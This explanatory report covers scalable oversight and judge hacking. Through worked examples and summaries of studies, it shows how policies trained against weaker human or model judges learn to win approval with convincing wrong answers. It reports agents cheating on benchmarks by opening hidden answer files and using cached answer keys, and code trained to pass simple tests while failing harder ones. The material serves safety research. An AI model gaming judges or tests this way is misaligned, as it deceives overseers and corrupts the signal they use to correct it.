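# Optimisation pressure in scalable oversight with weaker human judges

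## What it means to train a model against a weaker judge

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety that studies how weaker supervisors can give accurate feedback to stronger AI systems. Developers shape a language model largely by rewarding its better answers, as judged by a person or another model. As AI systems improve, more of their work becomes too long or too difficult for people to check in full, so some rewards go to answers that only look good. Debate and amplification are two proposals for making the rewards more accurate. Both still depend on a supervisor less capable than the system being trained, so the system can still earn rewards from its supervisor's mistakes.

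The judge is the person or model whose verdict supplies the training signal. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each question. Training changes those probabilities. Ground truth is whether an answer is correct or good, regardless of the judge's verdict.

### Training on a verdict

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's answers or say which of two they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and training then adjusts the first model, called the policy, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The first is what the developers want, such as a correct program. Checking this requires experts with no time limit and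 is very expensive. The second is what ordinary raters approve in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's prediction of those raters' judgements, which inherits their weaknesses and is the only one of the three used to train the policy.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) leaves out the human raters. A language model reads each answer, and its verdict becomes the reward.

Under either method, an update to the policy depends only on the score, so an answer that scores well because it is right gets the same reinforcement as one that scores equally well because it is long, confident or flattering. Suppose, for example, that 10% of a policy's answers are correct, 85% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the convincing wrong ones. In each round of training, the developers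 keep only the approved answers and train the policy to imitate them, so the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its approval rate.

| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are correct | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 10% | 85% |
| 1 | 54% | 38% | 69% |
| 3 | 83% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 16% | 21% |

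At first, the judge filters out the plainly wrong answers, and accuracy climbs steeply. Once those are gone, training favours convincing mistakes, because the judge approves 90% of them but only 80% of correct answers. The judge doesn't change, but it goes from being right 85% of the time to 21% because the policy has moved to the kind of answer the judge gets wrong. The policy in this example doesn't need to model the judge or want to deceive it. A smaller initial share of convincing mistakes would delay the decline but not prevent it.

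This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people make it the target. In the later rounds, the policy gets better verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. This is called judge hacking, and it is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended.

Real training runs show the same rise and fall. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solves about two thirds of the problems itself. When the judge's verdict was the sole reward and reference answers were used only for measurement, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell,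 and the verdicts became less and less accurate. Training on the reference answers instead took the policy's accuracy to about 77%.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a single policy learned to hack its judge in every set-up they tried. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the process prevents it. This hypothesis is much broader than their experiments, which cover only mathematics and a narrow family of judges.

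Evidence about human judges is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues ran RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems, then had paid evaluators assess the results. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models for the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts, attributes much of this to faults in the set-up. The reward model was not given the stories, and the training code cut them so short that in roughly 86 to 88% of cases the policy did not have enough information to answer either. The re-examination fixed these faults for one reward model, using a newer base model, and accuracy then rose from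 49% to 72% with no sign of hacking. When the stories were cut short again, accuracy dropped to near chance, but the hacking did not return.

The reviewers did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The remaining dispute is over how strongly ordinary RLHF brings out that incentive. The study's faults are still instructive, because a judge who lacks the information to recognise a right answer can reward only how an answer sounds. Anyone who oversees work beyond their own understanding is in the same position.

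### Gaming in current models

Developers have known about reward hacking for years, and finished models still do it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat to complete ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

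*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with a different method. It gave nine agents difficult assignments that called for honest work, and most of the assignments contained a planted clue that led to a way of cheating. For example, an agent that had to locate a photograph from visual evidence could find a pointer to the coordinates in the image's metadata. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In one run, after seven failed protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. An instruction not to cheat often lowered the rates but did not reliably bring them to zero.

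Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 appear in both benchmarks, and in both Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two. Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so neither benchmark estimates how often a model cheats in everyday use. Both mostly count acts such as opening a hidden answer file, which is cruder than persuading a judge. The results are still relevant to judges because Gray Swan attributes the cheating to training, in which a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task if passing earns the reward. The wide spread between models suggests that developers' choices have a large effect on how much a model cheats.

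### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a training or selection process favours answers that score well, regardless of why they score well. Training is one source of this pressure. Another is best-of-n, in which a developer draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The developer can adjust the pressure by changing n.

- What does the scheme train the model towards? The target may be a judge's approval of an answer, approval after an opponent has attacked the answer, or resemblance to an answer that the judge would have written. A persuasive mistake earns a reward only to the extent that the target lets it.
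- How far does training push the model? In the invented example, stopping after three rounds would have kept accuracy at 58%. Researchers often express the distance as a KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The difficulty is that the best stopping point is visible only to someone who knows the ground truth, and developers turn to a judge precisely where they do not.
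- What pushes back? A critic may point out the errors that the judge would have missed, a penalty may hold the policy near its starting point, or people may audit a sample of verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their policy on the judge's verdict alone, no opponent stood in its way.

A scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an opponent helps the judge catch a flawed answer, but it is also a model in training, so it too can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

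### The main schemes

Direct judging is the arrangement described so far. The policy gives an answer, the judge reads it, and the verdict is the reward.

In consultancy, a single model argues unopposed for its answer, although the judge may ask questions. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate. In many experiments they assign the model a side, which is wrong about half the time.

In debate, a proposer gives an answer, a critic argues against it, and the judge reads both and decides who is right. In another version, two debaters defend rival answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that competition would reveal flaws the judge could not have found alone.

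Amplification makes the overseer more capable by letting it consult copies of a model on sub-questions. Developers can then train a model to copy the answers the amplified overseer would give. This is imitative amplification, and its ideal limit is a construction called HCH. Alternatively, they can train the model to give the answers the amplified overseer rates highest, which is approval-based amplification.

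### Weaker people, and the models that stand in for them

Human judges will often be weaker than the models they judge, for reasons that have little to do with care or effort. Phan and colleagues note that AI systems have already resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a long-standing open question in mathematics, and very few people could assess such a proof unaided. A single attempt at a task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard fast human judgement of such attempts as hopelessly impractical. Even modest tasks are hard to judge under time pressure. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators ten minutes to assess a short program, and the evaluators misjudged 31% of programs before any RLHF.

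Experiments on oversight mostly use a weaker language model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) explicitly used weaker models as a substitute for human judges, and compared debate and consultancy with a baseline in which the judge answers the question alone. Researchers use models largely because they can judge far more cases than people can. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by model judges. Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can comfortably give; Kenton, Janzer and colleagues sampled their judge eight times for every answer.

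That comparison by Carro and colleagues is also the clearest warning about substituting model judges for human ones. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, before judges who had already recorded an opinion. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help them. Most model judges did not improve comparably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the difference between human and model judges comes from their initial accuracy. The study deliberately gave about half of the human judges a false belief, and a judge who is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve. However, the researchers also tried to induce false beliefs in the models, and the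 results were still mixed.

Model judges also have biases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong model judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favour answers because of their position, length or similarity to the judge's own writing. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models' ratings of debate speeches agreed with people's ratings about as well as people's agreed with one another, although strong models tended to give lower marks. Such agreement on ordinary text is only weak assurance for training, because optimisation moves a policy towards whatever unusual text the judge overrates, where a person and a model are most likely to disagree.

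A stand-in judge may also respond too little to differences in persuasiveness. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B both judged much less accurately when a lone consultant argued for the wrong side, but weak consultants swayed Qwen as much as strong ones did. An experiment with a judge like Qwen could easily miss the danger of a more persuasive policy.

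Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters against the human judges, so the gain they found in human accuracy came without optimisation pressure. Experiments with model judges cannot settle whether that gain would survive thousands of training steps towards whatever convinces people.

How realistic it is to use a model as the judge in an experiment depends on who will do the judging in practice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for the next generation, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. If they are right, a model judge is close to what would be used in real training, and the weak point becomes the people who must decide whether to trust it.

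## Measuring the pressure and testing the judge on its own

Before training a policy against a judge, a developer can test how reliable the judge is when answers are selected for its approval. The usual method is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the judge rates highest. At n = 1 the judge has no influence. As n grows, the judge rates the selected answers more highly, and on questions with known solutions the developer can check whether they are also correct.

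### Best-of-n and its distance from the original policy

Best-of-n defines a new policy that gives high-scoring answers more probability than the original policy does. Its KL divergence from the original is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new policy.

For a policy that almost never repeats itself, the figure follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. The best of n draws falls at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the selected answers. Therefore

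KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the result is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. At large n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a policy has two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one. Best-of-n can at most pick the preferred answer every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula overstates the divergence when one answer is likely enough to be drawn repeatedly, or when scores tie. It is close to exact for long free-form answers, which rarely repeat, but can be far off for short ones.

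### A pool of 100 answers

An invented example shows how the selection affects accuracy. Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely answers to a question. Sixty are correct, and the judge scores each of them 0.7. Thirty-nine are plainly wrong and score 0.3 each. One is wrong but persuasive and scores 0.95. The developer draws answers with replacement.

Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the persuasive answer is never drawn and at least one correct answer is. The first condition holds with probability 0.99^n, but that includes the 0.39^n of cases where every draw is plainly wrong, so accuracy is 0.99^n − 0.39^n.

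| n | Average judge score of the chosen answer | Accuracy | KL by the formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 90% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 37% | 3.62 | 2.45 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 5, and from n = 51 onward the selected answer is less likely to be correct than a single answer drawn at random. The judge's score keeps rising as n increases, so a developer who sees only the score cannot tell that accuracy has fallen.

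This judge is excellent by ordinary standards, misjudging one answer in a hundred, but it ranks that answer above the correct ones. If it had scored the persuasive answer 0.65, still far too high, accuracy would climb towards 100% as n grew, because any correct answer would beat it. A test of a judge under pressure therefore has to examine the answers it scores highest, and a random sample contains few of these.

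### Curves from experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall with language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose and then fell.

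Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that true quality, measured from its starting level, followed simple curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer.

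They also attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model that has only seen longer answers do better may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Well-behaved random noise in a judge's scores would not be enough to cause a decline, because true quality would still rise with the score, even though some answers would be selected by luck.

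Their results also show that KL divergence can compare two runs of one method but not the pressure exerted by different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same decline. A policy can drift far in directions that don't affect its score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Plotting true quality against the judge's score brought the two methods much closer together.

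Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among the policy's answers, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p the fraction of possible responses relevant to any one question. Once K passes the logarithm of the useful comparisons, more pressure can't raise the limit. The square root of a logarithm also grows very slowly, so doubling the attainable gain takes roughly the fourth power of the amount of data.

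To test this, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used up to 300,000 comparisons and values of n up to 8,192. The best gain over all values of n followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models, but the predicted form fitted significantly better for the larger ones. As in the earlier work, the experiments used no human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

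How soon a judge fails also depends on the task. The research group Arcadia Alignment drew answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judge them. On competitive programming problems, the judge's approval rose and accuracy fell as n increased from 1 to 20. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The experiment covered only 28 questions in three subjects, most of them chosen because Sonnet usually failed them, but the results are reason enough not to assume that a judge's performance on one task carries over to another.

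Best-of-n is also a weaker test than training. It selects separately for each question, whereas reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on the judge and use it on every question. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for a scheme to work in training.

### What to log

A developer needs a set of questions with reference answers that neither the judge nor the training process ever sees. The basic record is the share of answers the judge accepts, next to the share that are correct. When the first rises and the second does not, the judge is probably being hacked. Three further figures describe the judge:

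- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Chance is 0.5. It needs no cut-off between accepting and rejecting.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong.

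With TP and FP for the correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and correct answers it rejects, the Matthews coefficient is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose the judge accepts any answer in the pool of 100 that scores above 0.5. The selected answers then have the following figures.

| n | Judge accepts | Correct | Verdicts that are right | False positive rate | AUC | Matthews |
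|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% | 99% | 2.5% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 96% | 63% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At n = 10 the judge classifies 90% of the answers correctly, but only because most of them are correct and it accepts nearly all of them. Its Matthews coefficient is 0.03, so its verdicts carry almost no information about which answers are correct. The problem shows up earlier in AUC, which is already below chance at n = 4, just before accuracy peaks.

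These warnings appear only if the developer measures the judge on the selected answers. The judge's AUC on the original pool stays at 0.98 however much pressure the developer applies. The measurement also needs many samples, because wrong answers are rare near the peak. At n = 4, a thousand selected answers would include only about 63 wrong ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what can go wrong without an independent record. In systems that automatically rewrote prompts for legal and code review, agents found cached answer keys and reached a 100% pass rate when their true rate was 68%. Wahi now raises a warning whenever the training score improves from one round to the next but the held-out score does not. This is one practitioner's account, with as few as nine cases in some test suites, but the rule takes little effort to adopt.

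### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

How quickly a policy learns to hack a judge might depend on the judge's own skill or on the capability gap between the two. If it depends on the judge's skill, an earlier test of the judge remains informative for new policies, but if it depends on the gap, developers must run a new test for every stronger policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing different policies with different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each trained for 150 to 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. The reward was the judge's calibrated confidence that the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem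 and the solution but not the reference answer. The experiment included eight judges, 12 policy-judge pairings and 42 runs.

To compare judges with different starting points, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction is the rise in the false positive rate at that threshold, divided by the most it could have risen. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The last column of the table gives the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and the acceptance and accuracy columns compare the start with step 150.

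| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Judge accepts | Policy's accuracy | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
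| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not logged | 61% → 46.5% | 0.98 |

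Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. Average accuracy never improved by more than 3.7 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, which is about one standard error on 200 problems. Wang did not find the early phase of real improvement that Gao and colleagues saw.

A control run rewarded the same policies for matching the reference answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge explains that policy's failure to improve under the judge's rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), and the short training recipe may have been too weak to teach it anything.

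The accuracy of the answers generated during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer who watched only those answers would have drawn a different conclusion. In the four rising cases that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the policy had become more consistent. Its random samples moved closer to what was already its most likely answer, but that answer was correct no more often than before. Measuring the accuracy of the policy's single most likely answer on held-out problems avoids this illusion.

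The accepted wrong answers were fluent, ordinary solutions. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 accepted wrong answers and found that the first error was setting up the problem incorrectly in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between judge and policy sets the pace of hacking. The gap was the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, so a larger gap means a more capable judge relative to the policy. In both comparisons, hacking came sooner with the larger gap, whereas it should have come later if the gap set the pace. The 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, against 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, and the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pairing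 and 90 in the second. In the other comparison, it took 19 steps with the larger gap and 37 with the smaller.

Across all 12 pairings, the evidence is weaker. The rank correlation between a judge's initial AUC and its final fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the gap, the correlation was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations also reaches zero, so the data can't formally separate the explanations. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. All these intervals are too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies and so are not independent.

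A better judge is probably fooled less deeply, but it is unclear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. AUC is an imperfect guide even to depth. The Llama 8B and OLMo-2 7B judges started with nearly the same AUC against the same policy, but ended with fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.85. Wang also selected a more elaborate predictor and tested it on three new judges, where it did no better than AUC. Three judges are too few to settle whether it is a better predictor, since random guessing would rank them perfectly one time in six.

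All but one of these judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception, Qwen3 0.6B, came from a different model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as its policy. The experiment therefore barely tests the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the judge is clearly weaker than the policy. Kenton and colleagues did train a policy against a weaker judge, and found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster.

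### Having the judge answer first

The judges in these experiments read a proposed answer and then gave a verdict. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this order is the weakness, because a judge that starts from someone else's answer tends to assess whether it looks plausible.

In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them itself and trained on its own preferences. After two rounds the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the same training rewarded agreement with the reference answers instead, the gap between the judge's approval and accuracy did not grow.

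Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The choice matters, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Writing a for accuracy, f for the false positive rate and m for the share of correct answers the judge rejects,

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − a·m ≤ 1 − a.

When the model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. Policies are therefore most exposed on problems they usually get wrong, which are also the problems where developers most want a judge's help.

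Other judges did not solve the problem, and voting adds little protection when judges share a weakness. The false positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 57% to 77% on the same policy's answers, although nobody had trained the policy against it. Requiring agreement among judges from three model families still let through 55% of wrong answers. When Zhou made that agreement the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and they jointly accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%.

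The remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On 128 test problems, a judge told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, with the policy's solution still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A stricter judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution and accepted only a matching answer. When used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

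This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problems itself. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Here the judge could solve 93% of them. Zhou also tested the method on programming problems with best-of-16 selection. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own answer first cut the gap between acceptance and true success from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

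Committing first has another drawback when the judge is weaker than the policy. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct answer to a problem it gets wrong. A judge that can solve 30% of the problems would give the policy no credit for solving the other 70%, and would reward it for repeating the judge's mistakes. Committing first is a good default for checking work within the judge's ability, but it can't by itself supervise work beyond that. It also needs answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers.

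### Human judges

The same measurements can be made with human judges, but every point on the curve requires new human verdicts. Wen and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring human judges under pressure. They tracked approval and correctness, and also the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Holding the questions fixed shows whether the wrong answers themselves became more convincing.

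The programming half of their study is more informative because it doesn't use the shortened stories that undermined the other half. In a pilot, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

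After training, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. They could write and run their own tests, but the policy had learned to produce programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable. The study used ten students, a 7-billion-parameter model and a much narrower reward than a developer would normally choose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current training. The study still shows that a policy can learn to defeat people's checking habits without interacting with them, if the reward imitates those habits closely enough.

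The main obstacle to repeating such tests at several levels of pressure is the time they take. By a standard sample-size calculation, reliably detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50% requires about 385 wrong answers at each level. At ten minutes per program, that is about 64 hours of work per level, whereas Wen and colleagues' entire study used 150 hours.

Newer evidence concerns persuasion more broadly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral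 chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is a concern for judges who work outside their expertise.

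Participants in these conversations were not judging whether an answer was correct, and a persuader with a true case can also move opinion. The researchers prompted the models to persuade but did not train them against the participants, so the results describe persuasiveness before any optimisation against those judges. The finding about the length limit is the most useful one for designing an oversight scheme. A developer can easily cap how much a policy writes, and how fast, and can test whether the cap lowers the false positive rate by giving people the same wrong answers with long and short arguments.

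## Choosing between imitation and approval in amplification

Unlike a judge working alone, whose skill is fixed, an amplified overseer improves along with the model it consults. A model can be trained to imitate this overseer's answers or to seek its highest ratings. Researchers disagree about how much this choice changes the optimisation pressure to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

### One question through the loop

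Iterated amplification, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, alternates between two steps. Amplification produces a better answer by putting more work into the question, and distillation trains a single model to give answers of that quality directly. William Saunders's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) describes a five-step version that relies on imitation. Suppose a city council wants to know whether to repair or replace an old bridge.

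1. Experts show how they would divide the question. One of them asks what each option costs, how long a repaired bridge would last and how much traffic to expect, then combines the answers into a recommendation.
2. The developers train a model to imitate each of these moves.
3. For amplification, many copies of the model work together. One copy receives the bridge question and passes the cost question to another, which may divide it again into steel, labour and detours. The answers travel back up to the first copy, which writes the recommendation.
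4. For distillation, the developers train the model to give the group's recommendation without consulting anyone.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4. One copy can now do what previously took a group, so a new group can attempt a larger question, such as planning repairs for every bridge in the city.

In other versions, a person stays at the top and consults the copies. Either way, the amplified overseer is the person or model at the top together with its helpers.

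Distillation reduces the number of calls needed. If an overseer consults ten copies, each of which consults ten more, one answer takes 1,111 calls over three levels of consultation. With a distilled model, it takes only 11 calls per round, one for the overseer and ten for its helpers.

The ideal limit of this process is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a machine that answers every question exactly as a person called Hugh would if Hugh could consult that same machine. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, objected that this definition probably has many solutions, some strange. For example, if Hugh passed every question to the machine unchanged and repeated its reply, any answer would satisfy the definition. A tree of fixed depth avoids the ambiguity because the people at the bottom have no machine to consult.

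### Copying an answer or seeking a high rating

In imitative amplification, the overseer writes its own recommendation about the bridge, and training makes the model more likely to produce that recommendation. In approval-based amplification, the model writes a recommendation, the overseer rates it, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. The overseer can also compare two answers, which is often easier than giving a score.

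When a model is trained on approval, the overseer reads and scores its answers, so training rewards any wording that fools the overseer. Imitation lets the overseer write an answer for the model to copy without seeing the model's own attempt. The model still influences the overseer through the copies of it that help with the task, but training does not reward it for doing so.

Ratings also cost money. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, developers must rate fewer than one answer in ten to keep the overseer's share of the total cost below half. They then need another way to learn from the unrated answers.

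### Hubinger's case for imitation

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defends imitation using what he calls outer alignment at optimum. Training minimises a loss function, which measures how far a model is from its target. A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what the developers want, even if it makes honest mistakes.

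Real training never reaches the minimum of the loss function, but Hubinger cares about that minimum because better training gets closer to it. A loss function with a bad minimum can therefore become more dangerous as training methods improve. His argument uses a common division of Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | How the measure goes wrong | Effect of outer alignment at optimum |
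|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors in the score | Prevents it at the optimum, though not before |
| Extremal | The score tracks quality in ordinary cases but not at the extremes | Almost entirely prevents it |
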